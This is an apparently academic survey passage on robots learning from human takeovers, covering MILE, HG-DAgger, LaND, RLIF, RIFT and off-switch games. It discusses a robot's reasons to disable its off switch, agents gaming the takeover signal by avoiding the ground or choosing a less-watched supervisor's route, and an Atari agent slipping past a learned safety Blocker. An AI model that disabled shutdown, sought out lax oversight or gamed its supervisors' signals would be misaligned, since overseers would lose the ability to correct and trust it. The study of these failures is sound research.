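The substitution works only if values are the supervisor's only reason for preferring one action to another. Suppose the supervisor passes people on the left 95% of the time out of habit, although passing on the right would be just as good. The difference in log-probabilities is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so the learner would treat passing on the right as a mistake almost three times as bad as passing close.

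### The two-part loss

For tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, MILE minimises a weighted sum:

loss = λ × (takeover loss) + (1 − λ) × (action loss)

The takeover loss covers every step and measures how badly the model predicted whether the supervisor would take over. If the predicted probability of a takeover is 0.31, a takeover adds −ln 0.31 = 1.17 to the loss, and a step without one adds −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The action loss covers only the steps with a takeover. It is the negative log-probability that the robot's policy gives to the supervisor's action, so minimizing it is ordinary imitation of the corrections. Korkmaz and Bıyık weight the two losses equally, with λ = 0.5. For tasks with a small set of actions, they use a single loss that treats "no takeover" as one more action.

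Steps without a takeover affect the policy through the first part. Training can make such a step more predictable by raising the probability of the actions the supervisor expected, which amounts to judging them good enough. HG-DAgger does not train on these steps. Other methods train the policy to copy the robot's own actions on them, so they also reinforce actions the supervisor merely tolerated.

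But the takeover loss also trains the mental model, so the same log can fit two explanations. A supervisor may leave the robot alone because its usual behaviour is good, or because they expect better behaviour than it will deliver. To reduce this ambiguity in their real-robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık showed each person three runs of the initial policy and gave the mental-model network the same runs as a starting point.

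### MILE in simulation and on a robot arm

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. The robot started with a weak policy, and a well-trained expert policy played the supervisor. This simulated supervisor followed MILE's own takeover formula, with the expert's log-probabilities in place of true action values. The tests therefore cannot show whether a real person's log-probabilities measure value.

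The researchers compared MILE with five other methods, giving every method the same number of takeovers. The others included HG-DAgger and RLIF, as well as IWR and Sirius, which imitate both the corrections and the robot's uninterrupted actions, with different weights. The fifth used a neural network to predict the supervisor's interventions without any model of why they happen.

After a single round of data collection, usually 15 episodes, MILE had the best or joint-best result on every task, tying with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the spacecraft task and with RLIF on the peg task. On the drawer and peg tasks, the researchers also ran 20 rounds of one episode each. MILE matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it, while the other methods mostly fell short.

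On the drawer task, the other methods then received up to five expert demonstrations. MILE received none and still beat RLIF. The imitation methods became competitive with MILE but levelled off at about the expert's success rate.

The comparison with RLIF is weak evidence that the noisy-rational model describes supervisors better than a threshold does, because reinforcement learning usually needs much more experience than 15 episodes. Korkmaz and Bıyık also suggest that RLIF had too little data. The comparison with IWR and Sirius is more informative about the takeover model, because those methods also learn from the steps without a takeover but use rules of thumb to weight them.

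In the real-world test, a robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box, using camera images and the position of its gripper. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human-controlled runs, could not do the task. A person watched and could take over with a game controller. MILE reached 80% success after 12 runs with takeovers, in four rounds of three, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little. RLIF was not in this comparison. The result shows that MILE can learn from a real person's takeovers, and a separate user study examined how well it predicts them.

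### What the reward could still be

A policy is enough if the same robot will keep doing the same job. Training a different robot, or using the same one somewhere new, may require the reward behind the policy. Even perfect knowledge of the value gaps does not completely determine that reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible for many kinds of data, assuming the learner has unlimited data. One of its theorems covers a Boltzmann-rational policy, which contains the same information as the value gaps. The paper proves that exactly two kinds of change to the reward, alone or combined, leave such a policy unchanged.

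The first is potential shaping, which assigns every state s an arbitrary number h(s) and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The number added for arriving in a state cancels the one subtracted for leaving it, so over the whole future only −h(s) for the starting state remains. This shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. If h is 100 in the corridor, the cart's values become −90, −91, −94 and −100, and the gaps stay at 0, 1, 4 and 10. The learner can therefore compare the moves, but it can't tell how good it is to be in the corridor.

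The second change alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a robot throws parcels at a bin and hits it half the time. A reward of 2 for a hit and 0 for a miss averages 1 per throw, and so does a reward of 1 for any throw. A supervisor who must decide before the parcel lands would take over equally often under both rewards. If the learner does not know the noise scale, a third possible change is to multiply the whole reward by a positive number.

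All the remaining rewards agree on the best policy in the same environment, but they can disagree when the environment changes. If a wider bin raises the hit rate to 90%, a throw is worth 1.8 under the first reward and still 1 under the second, and the old takeovers give no reason to prefer either reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions have changed, the learned reward can assign any expected value to an action. This result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the second kind of change to the reward is no longer possible.

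Knowing the size of the gaps can still help in a new situation. Suppose there is no room to pass wide and the corridor floor is wet, so an attempt to pass close ends in a scrape with probability p. The attempt has an average gap of 1 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 1 + 9p, compared with 4 for waiting, so the cart should attempt it only if p is below 1/3. A learner that knows only the order of the moves cannot work this out. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones, which show only the order.

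Chan and colleagues describe a case where a robot must know the exact reward to act well after the environment changes. The robot can learn that reward from a noisy person's behaviour but not from a perfectly rational person's. The learner in their example already knows the form of the reward and is missing only one number, so the example does not contradict the pessimistic result about changed environments. A learner that has to infer the whole function is in a worse position. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy data depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise, which a learner normally has to assume.

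### Stop buttons and off switches

A person with a stop button can be noisily rational too. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for their choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue:

chance of pressing = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward if it stops − reward if it continues)))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function, and with suitable scaling it is almost identical to the normal curve in MILE. A larger β means a more reliable person. As β grows without limit, the agent can learn from a press only that stopping was at least as good as continuing, not how much better it was. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it describes the most random choices a person can make while staying, on average, within a fixed distance of the best.

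Stopping the cart makes it wait, which is worth 6. With β = 0.5, the supervisor would press the button in 12% of meetings when the cart was about to pass wide, 18% when it was about to pass close, 50% when it was about to wait anyway and 95% when it was about to scrape a shelf. The rate is 50% even when pressing changes nothing because the formula leaves out the effort of pressing. In the MILE model, the same supervisor objects to waiting 84% of the time, because they could pass wide themselves, whereas a supervisor with only a stop button cannot improve on waiting.

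Some supervisors can either stop the robot with a button or correct it with a joystick. Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner can also learn from which one the supervisor chooses. A person who stops the robot when they could have corrected it presumably thought stopping was the better response, and the learner can model this as another noisily rational choice.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model of the human to analyze when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows the action's utility U, and switching off has utility 0. A rational human follows a threshold rule, allowing the action if U is at least 0. A noisy human allows it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/b)), where a larger b means more noise.

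Suppose the robot believes that a shortcut has a 75% chance of being worth 4 and a 25% chance of being worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average. Letting a rational human decide is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the human blocks the shortcut whenever it is bad. With a slightly noisy human (b = 2), deferring is still worth about 2.6. With a very noisy one (b = 10), it falls to about 1.3, so the robot would do better to act at once.

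Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

advantage of deferring = v × (average slope of the human's response) − |m| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its utility rises. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and deferring can only do harm. A noisy human's slope is also close to zero where they almost always allow the action or almost always block it. The cart's learner had the same problem with the scrape, where the takeover rate barely changed with the size of the gap.

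A perfectly rational supervisor is ideal in this game because the robot has one action to decide on and only needs to know whether U is positive. Perfect rationality is not ideal for learning the size of a gap. To plan for a wet corridor, the robot needs to know how bad each mistake would be.

The three models differ most in what they assume the human knows:

| Model | What the human compares | What the human knows about the robot's next action | Effort cost |
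|---|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Their own action and the robot's expected action | A prediction | Yes |
| Jeon and colleagues, stop button | Stopping now and continuing | The path it will take | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The proposed action and switching off | The action and its exact utility | No |

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant. When each side sees only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because the robot may know something the human does not. Partial views also limit what an agent can learn from takeovers. If a gripper's force sensor shows that a glass is about to crack but the supervisor has only a camera view, the absence of a takeover is not evidence that the grip is safe.

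## What is learned if nothing is assumed about the supervisor's values?

A learner can use takeovers without assuming anything about what the supervisor wants. It can copy what the supervisor does after taking over and ignore when the takeover happened, as HG-DAgger does. Or it can predict or penalise takeovers and train the agent to cause as few as possible. Researchers have used both approaches on real vehicles and robots with some success. But without a model of when and why the supervisor takes over, the learner cannot separate the supervisor's values from their skill, effort and attention, so all of these shape what the agent learns.

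### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger, an older method in which the agent drives and an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. This shows the agent how to handle its own mistakes, which rarely occur in ordinary demonstrations. But in a moving car, the expert's steering takes effect only some of the time, or never, and people steer badly without that feedback. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) therefore lets the expert take over at will and keep full control until they hand it back.

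"HG-DAgger: Interactive Imitation Learning with Human Experts" describes the supervisor with a "permitted set" of states that the expert judges to be safe. The expert takes over when the car leaves this set and steers it back. But the policy's training doesn't use the set. The policy only imitates the expert's actions, so a correction after a slight drift counts as much as one just before a crash.

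Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The policy started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the test drives, HG-DAgger's car never collided or left the road. DAgger's car collided once and left the road once, and a car trained only on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was. The researchers warn that the drives were too short for firm conclusions.

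An agent that imitates its supervisor picks up the supervisor's clumsiness as well as their skill. In the pen-turning simulations of Luo and colleagues, HG-DAgger succeeded 29% of the time with a supervisor whose own success rate was about 10%, 60% with one at about 40%, and 73% with one at about 90%. Imitating demonstrations without any takeovers gave 54%, so the worst supervisor's corrections seem to have made the agent worse.

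The timing of takeovers still affects an agent that ignores it, because the moment of the switch determines where the corrective demonstration begins (*TimelyDAgger*, 2026). A supervisor who steps in early demonstrates gentle corrections near the middle of the lane, while one who waits demonstrates emergency manoeuvres. The agent may also copy the pace of a correction, which depends on the operator and the controls (*PathTime-VLA*, 2026). A robot arm could therefore learn to hesitate because its operator's joystick was awkward to use. *PathTime-VLA* learns the arm's path from the corrections and uses the outcome of the task to improve the arm's timing.

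Some newer methods go beyond copying by assuming more about the supervisor. *TakeAD* (2025) first imitates an expert's driving after takeovers and then applies Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. This requires an assumption about which driving the expert prefers. *OopsieRecover* (2026) argues that copying works only where the agent has seen enough corrections in similar states. It builds what amounts to a takeover model in words by having a vision-language model propose several explanations for a takeover and keeping those that also fit the other takeovers.

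Kelly and colleagues do use the moment of takeover, but only to find out where the agent is unreliable. Their policy consists of several neural networks, and the more these disagree about an action, the higher the policy's "doubt". The researchers record the doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of the recordings to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained car collided about 12 times less often per metre when it started from states where its doubt was below the threshold than from states where it was above. The threshold has no effect on the policy itself.

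### Predicting takeovers on a pavement

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements by predicting takeovers. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Every half metre, the robot saved its camera image, its steering command and whether it was driving itself. A neural network then learned to predict the probability of a takeover at each of the next H steps from the current image and a planned series of steering commands.

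To drive, the robot compares thousands of such plans and starts on the one with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ predicted takeover probability + α × Σ (steering − desired heading)²

The second sum lets a user tell the robot which way to turn at a junction. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero, which left avoiding takeovers as the robot's only aim.

The training data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 takeovers, or one every 9 m. On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 m between takeovers. An imitation method trained on the same data, excluding everything within 2 m of a takeover, averaged 13.4 m. A reinforcement learning method trained on the takeover penalty alone, three years before RLIF, averaged only 2.0 m. That method also used a different algorithm and processed images differently, so its result is weak evidence about the penalty itself.

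Further training on data from a separate 1.3 km stretch raised the average distance between takeovers on that stretch from 101 m to 218 m. That is a drop from about 13 takeovers to about 6, and with so few takeovers the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids takeovers will also do its task, because "the task is specified implicitly" by the takeovers. This was a reasonable assumption on the pavement, where the robot chose its heading but not its speed. It could not avoid takeovers by stopping, and a robot that keeps moving along a narrow pavement makes progress almost automatically. A delivery robot that controlled its own speed could avoid most takeovers by staying parked. The evaluation measured only the distance between takeovers, so it would not have shown whether a robot was doing the task well or only avoiding takeovers.

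The network's outputs also overestimate the takeover probability φ, because Kahn and colleagues filled half of each training batch with examples that ended in a takeover, although takeovers are much rarer in the log. This helps the network learn from rare events. The overestimate matters little for choosing between plans, but a learner that inferred value gaps from the rates, as in the noisy-rational model, would have to correct for it.

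### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

Pronovost and colleagues work out how much of an agent's behaviour remains undetermined once it has learned to avoid takeovers perfectly. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often the agent does each action in each state:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (chance of being in s and doing a at step t)

Later steps count for less, as they do in the value of an action, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies add up to 1. The takeover rate of a policy is then the average of φ, weighted by these frequencies:

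takeover rate = Σ d(s,a) × φ(s,a)

For the delivery cart, which always meets people in the same state, a policy is four frequencies, one for each move, that add up to 1. The possible combinations form a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. At each corner, the cart always makes one particular move, and at every other point it mixes moves. In a larger problem, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions.

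The takeover rate is a weighted sum, so it changes steadily in one direction across the solid. It may be lowest at a single corner. If several corners tie for lowest, so does every point between them, and the minimum is an edge or a whole side. Corners, edges and sides are all called faces, so the minimum-takeover set, which contains all the behaviours with the fewest possible takeovers, is always a face of the solid. This holds if the agent can follow any random mixture of actions. A neural network may not be able to, in which case the geometry is only an idealisation.

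Suppose that the cart's supervisor always takes over above the threshold δ and never below it:

| Threshold δ | Moves that cause no takeover | Minimum-takeover set | Largest difference in value within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pass wide | A corner | 0 |
| 2 | Pass wide, pass close | An edge | 1 |
| 5 | Pass wide, pass close, wait | A triangular side | 4 |

The last column gives Pronovost and colleagues' measure of informativeness, which is the largest difference in task reward between any two behaviours in the minimum-takeover set. A small value means the takeovers are informative, because the task reward is nearly the same whichever of these behaviours the agent adopts.

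If the measure is at most ε, every behaviour in the set comes within ε of the best one in the set, but the measure does not account for better behaviours that the supervisor's takeovers have excluded. Calculating it also requires the true task reward, so a researcher can do it in a simulation, but a learner with only a log of takeovers cannot.

### Zero reward on what remains

When many behaviours are tied, the training algorithm determines which one the agent learns. RLIF's algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. It encourages exploration, but it also breaks the tie between behaviours.

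Pronovost and colleagues analyse a general version, in which the agent minimises

takeover rate + ω × average difference from a reference policy q

The difference between the agent's policy π and the reference policy q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln π(a|s) − ln q(a|s) over the actions the agent takes. The weight ω sets how much this difference counts. As ω shrinks towards zero, avoiding takeovers takes priority, and the reference policy only decides between policies that avoid them equally well.

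If nothing is assumed about the supervisor's values, the agent provably behaves as if the supervisor's objections were part of the environment. It acts as if actions that lead to avoidable takeovers did not exist, and it maximises a new reward, ln q(a|s), plus the bonus for randomness. The result requires that some policy avoids takeovers completely.

An ordinary entropy bonus corresponds to a reference policy that chooses all actions equally often. For the cart, q is 1/4 for every move, so the reward is always ln(1/4) = −1.39. A constant reward favours no action, so it has the same effect as a reward of zero, and the cart would make each permitted move equally often. At δ = 5, that gives an average value of (10 + 9 + 6)/3 = 8.3, compared with 10 for always passing wide. At δ = 2, the average is 9.5.

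In a longer task, the agent also gets the bonus for randomness at later steps, so it would tend to move towards places where many actions don't lead to a takeover. This could lead it to avoid the difficult part of a task, where a supervisor is likely to be strict.

The analysis is consistent with RLIF's good results on the simulated hopping and pen tasks. The supervisor in those tasks objected to losses of about 3%, so a tie-breaking rule can make little difference. RLIF's guarantee is also weak when the threshold is large.

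A better tie-breaking rule can help, but Pronovost and colleagues prove that none suits every task. If a rule selects one behaviour from a set of two or more, any other behaviour in the set must take some action in some state more or less often than the selected one. A reward can then be defined as 1 for that action in that state if the other behaviour takes it more often, −1 if it takes it less often, and 0 for everything else. The other behaviour scores higher under this reward, so the rule has failed. This reward is artificial, and a rule could still work well for most tasks that people care about. But we can't tell from the takeovers which rule that is, so the information has to come from another source.

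### The lander that avoids the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested the theory with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. In one experiment, the simulated supervisor took over only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF's penalty learned to avoid takeovers entirely by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

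The researchers also tried other takeover rules, some based on the craft's horizontal movement. They found these rules by plotting an expert's flights and marking regions the expert never entered. RLIF again learned to avoid takeovers but not to land, and separate training runs produced quite different flights, as one would expect if the penalty leaves many behaviours tied, because small chance differences in training can then determine which one is learned.

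A more systematic comparison used a threshold supervisor, with the threshold δ set to 5, 3 or 1. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse as the threshold rose. The same pattern appeared in simulations of a walking robot and a running one called Half Cheetah. RLIF's cheetah bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, which its supervisor accepted.

All the takeovers in these experiments were emergency stops, so RLIF lacked the supervisor-controlled steps it normally trains on. The comparison therefore tests the bare penalty more than it tests RLIF as Luo and colleagues used it. The supervisors were also programs, which let the researchers vary the threshold precisely, but the experiments don't show how informative a real person's takeovers are.

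### Using the prior policy to break ties

An agent usually has a prior policy, for instance from imitating demonstrations, before anyone supervises it. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses this policy as the reference q. The agent avoids takeovers and otherwise changes its earlier behaviour as little as possible.

Suppose that the cart begins with a mediocre policy, and that its supervisor objects only to scraping a shelf (δ = 5):

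| Policy | Pass wide | Pass close | Wait | Scrape | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Bare penalty with entropy bonus | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 8.3 |
| RIFT | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 9.3 |

RIFT removes the scrapes and keeps the other moves in the same proportions to each other. The takeovers contain no evidence that passing wide is better than waiting, but the prior policy already passes wide more often than it waits.

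If the prior policy had bad habits, RIFT would preserve those too. Suppose the prior policy waits 60% of the time, scrapes 20%, passes wide 10%, and passes close 10%. RIFT would then wait 75% of the time, for an average value of 6.9. This is better than the prior policy's 5.5 but worse than the 8.3 that the cart would get by choosing at random among the permitted moves.

The method multiplies the prior probability of each action by a factor that depends on the takeovers the action leads to. For the cart, the factor for a scrape is exp(−1/ω). With ω = 0.1, this is about 0.00005, and scrapes practically disappear. With ω = 1, it is 0.37, and the cart would still scrape a shelf in about 8% of meetings. A very small ω causes a different problem, because the algorithm then has to estimate tiny differences in reward accurately. In the experiments, values of ω across one or two orders of magnitude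 worked almost equally well.

Residual Q-learning, an existing algorithm, makes the calculation possible in longer tasks. It adjusts a policy to a new reward without needing the reward that the policy originally maximised, so it suits policies learned from demonstrations, for which nobody wrote down a reward.

RIFT landed successfully in cases where RLIF stayed in the air, and it outperformed RLIF across the range of thresholds. In the Lunar Lander runs without delays or false alarms, for example, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 62% to 66% for RLIF. RIFT's advantage was greatest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior policy was good. When the supervisor watched only horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes crashed, because neither the takeovers nor the prior policy reliably prevented crashes.

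RIFT can also learn behavior that its prior policy lacks. In one set of experiments, the supervisor objected even to some of the expert's landings because they descended too fast. RIFT learned to approach the pad more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

These results depend on what the prior policy contains. The researchers made their prior policies by imitating an optimal policy with varying success, so even the weaker ones contained information about the true task. As a counterexample, they also trained a prior policy from scratch on only the takeover penalty. It landed almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. The prior policy had already learned what it could from the takeovers, and it had no other information about the task.

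Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT as giving "provable improvement over the prior", but the improvement they prove is in the takeover rate. An agent that optimises the objective exactly will provoke no more takeovers than its prior policy, though it could still do the task worse. A separate bound covers task performance, and it requires ln q(a|s) to be close to the true reward for every remaining action, which is a demanding condition for a policy learned from demonstrations.

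Another of their results is that, to a first approximation, a small step of training on takeovers makes the agent more like an expert whenever the agent provokes more takeovers than the expert would under the same supervisor. This effect disappears once the two rates are equal. For the cart with δ = 5, that happens as soon as it stops scraping shelves, however much it waits.

### When a takeover ends the episode

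An emergency stop ends the robot's run, so a programmer might naturally tell the learning algorithm that the episode has ended. This can teach the agent to avoid takeovers even if they carry no penalty.

Reinforcement learning software distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used programming interface, calls them termination and truncation. After a termination, the algorithm counts all later value as zero. After a truncation, such as a time limit, the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the algorithm adds an estimate of what they would have been worth. For a step that causes a takeover, leading to a new state s′, the algorithm trains the action's value towards one of these targets:

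termination: −1

truncation: −1 + γV(s′)

V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from s′. Suppose the cart has three permitted moves and receives an entropy bonus of 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted future bonuses add up to about 11, so a step without a takeover has a target of about 10.9. With truncation, a takeover lowers the target by the penalty of 1, to about 9.9. With termination, a takeover lowers it to −1, a drop of almost 12.

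Pronovost and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a lander with termination and set the takeover penalty to zero. The agent learned to avoid takeovers and its success rate collapsed, even though it had no reason to change its prior policy. They therefore treat emergency stops as truncations.

They attribute the collapse to the rewards that the agent loses when an episode ends. In theory, though, following the prior policy exactly scores zero at every step, so the agent should lose nothing by ending early. The practical algorithm approximates the prior policy and uses its own entropy bonus, and these may not cancel as they do in theory.

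The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the ordinary rewards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where a positive reward per step acts as a bonus for survival. With negative rewards, the agent gains by ending the episode early. If the cart received −0.1 per step, for example to encourage speed, its future would be worth about −10, so it would do better to provoke a takeover and receive −1. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests for this bias, identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always prefers to end episodes early does well on the −1 test and badly on the +1 test.

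Termination can also be deliberate. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses emergency stops to speed up learning when the task reward is already known. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending the episode with no further reward is the harshest penalty available. The agent wastes less time exploring states it will never need.

If the supervisor stops the agent only in states that an expert never visits, the best policy under the stops is provably at least as good as the expert. If the supervisor also stops the agent in states that the expert does visit, that policy can be worse than the expert by at most the length of the episode times the sum of the expert's chances of visiting each of those states. If an episode has 100 steps and the chances sum to 0.02, the loss is at most 2. The agent can use the known reward to choose what to do in the states where it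 isn't stopped, which it could not do with the penalty alone.

LaND builds in a similar assumption. When a takeover occurs before the last step of a training example, Kahn and colleagues fill the remaining steps with random steering commands and further takeovers. In a ten-step plan, a takeover at step 3 counts as eight takeovers and one at step 9 counts as two, so the robot learns to delay takeovers as well as avoid them.

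### Two corridors and two supervisors

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor applies the same standard everywhere. In practice, the effort of taking over varies with what else the supervisor is doing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes people as making corrections once the error exceeds what they tolerate. If this tolerance differs between places, an agent that avoids takeovers will learn the difference.

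Suppose that the delivery cart uses two corridors with the same shelves, the same people and the same action values. Each corridor has its own supervisor, and both of them judge the cart's moves in the same way, with a noise scale of σ = 2. One supervisor is attentive, with an effort cost of c = 2. The other is busy with different work, so taking over costs more effort, c = 6. The noisy-rational formula of Korkmaz and Bıyık gives the attentive supervisor the same takeover probabilities as in the earlier example, and the busy one lower ones:

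| The cart's move | Value gap | Attentive supervisor, c = 2 | Busy supervisor, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Pass close | 1 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
| Stop and wait | 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Scrape a shelf | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Within each corridor, the takeover penalty ranks the moves correctly, and a cart that has to stay in one corridor will learn to pass wide. But if the cart can choose its route, the penalty is lower in the busy supervisor's corridor, where passing wide leads to almost no takeovers, than in the watched corridor, where it leads to 0.16 per meeting. The busy supervisor's route would have the lower penalty even if it were longer, unless someone at the junction objected to the detour more than about 16% of the time.

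The penalty is also the same, 0.16, for stopping and waiting under the busy supervisor as for making the best possible move under the attentive one, even though the first loses 4 in value and the second loses nothing. A learner that knew the two effort costs could correct for them, but one that assumes nothing about the supervisors has only the rates to go on.

Pronovost and colleagues' measure does not detect this problem. If nobody objects to the route itself, the minimum-takeover set contains only one behaviour, using the busy supervisor's corridor and passing wide. The largest difference in reward within the set is then zero, so the measure counts the takeovers as perfectly informative. The takeovers do determine what the cart will do, but its choice of corridor comes from one supervisor's workload.

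A prior policy helps only if it is given enough weight. Suppose that the prior policy takes the watched corridor 90% of the time, because it is shorter, and that the cart passes wide in both corridors. With one meeting per trip, RIFT multiplies the prior odds of 9 to 1 by exp(−0.157/ω), where 0.157 is the difference between the takeover rates. With ω = 0.1, the cart still takes the watched corridor about 65% of the time. With ω = 0.01, it practically never does. A small ω makes the agent follow the takeovers closely, and here the takeover rates differ because the supervisor's attention differs.

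HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, would not learn to prefer the busy corridor, because both supervisors pass wide when they take control and so teach the same move. Its weakness in this example is different: it would get less training data from the busy supervisor, who tolerates more. If the cart waits at every meeting, it receives 84 corrections per 100 meetings in the watched corridor and 16 in the busy one. If the two corridors looked different to the cart's camera, it would take longer to improve in the busy one.

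## When is the result a safety constraint?

A learner could infer a rule such as "never scrape a shelf" from human takeovers of the delivery cart. Like the minimum-takeover sets that Pronovost and colleagues describe, this rule would not specify the cart's task. The takeovers justify such a rule only if the supervisor takes over because of danger, does not weigh that danger against task reward, and would take over in the same situations if the task changed.

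With a threshold of δ = 2, the cart's supervisor takes over both when the cart waits and when it scrapes a shelf. A learner that turned both into prohibitions would forbid stopping, which is the cart's safest move. With δ = 5, the supervisor takes over only when the cart scrapes a shelf, so the same learner would forbid only scraping, which is a sensible rule. Real supervisors often take over because of inefficiency, such as the stalls in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

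Clear instructions to the supervisor can help a learner infer a safety constraint from takeovers. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), the operator takes over to prevent outcomes that are hard to recover from, such as a part wedging deeply, and does not correct mild inefficiency. But the operator sometimes takes over when the risk is low, to demonstrate recoveries that the robot would rarely discover alone. The training treats both kinds of takeover alike, so the operator would need to label them for a learner to infer a constraint.

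A constraint must also hold however much the agent could gain by breaking it. The threshold and noisy-rational models don't guarantee this, because in both the supervisor compares values. If scraping a shelf got a defibrillator to a patient sooner, the value gap could disappear, and the supervisor would let the cart scrape it. Avoiding the shelf is a constraint only if the supervisor would take over even then.

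The supervisor objects to waiting because it makes the delivery late. When the cart returns empty, there is no delivery to delay, so the takeovers for waiting should stop, while the takeovers for scraping should continue. A log from a single task cannot show this difference.

### A penalty that the agent can outweigh

Suppose the cart receives a task reward and a penalty of 1 for each takeover, and scraping past a person triggers a takeover but saves time worth 3. The cart gains 2 by scraping, so training will teach it to scrape. A constraint removes that option. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that the agent may not use. It also removes any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until no such actions remain.

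An agent trained only on the takeover penalty, as in RLIF, has no task reward that could outweigh the penalty. But it can still accept one takeover to avoid others. It scores better with one takeover for a dangerous manoeuvre than with two for slowness.

In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a constraint. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use a standard way of finding one. The agent trains on

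task reward − λ × constraint violations

and after each round the algorithm raises the weight λ if the agent still violates the constraint more than it may. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 after each round in which the cart scrapes, it reaches 3 after six rounds. Any further increase makes scraping a loss.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) trains an agent with unconstrained reinforcement learning while an automatic mechanism intervenes to keep it safe. The paper's safety guarantees still apply after the mechanism is removed, so takeovers during training can produce an agent that obeys a constraint without supervision.

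### Blocking what a human would block

In practice, even a penalty larger than any possible gain may fail. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared penalties with blocking in three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while driving slowly during learning is suboptimal but tolerable. An overseer who follows this definition in effect takes over in ways that a learner can treat as a constraint.

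For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set a low threshold for blocking, because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action.

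Nothing in an Atari game is truly dangerous, so the experimenters had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. In both games, the agent learned to play well without a single catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000.

In Road Runner, the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, but there were many ways to lose one. Dying at the right moment also let it repeat the level and score more points. The first Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Deaths then rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and trained a new Blocker. This cut deaths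 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but did not eliminate them.

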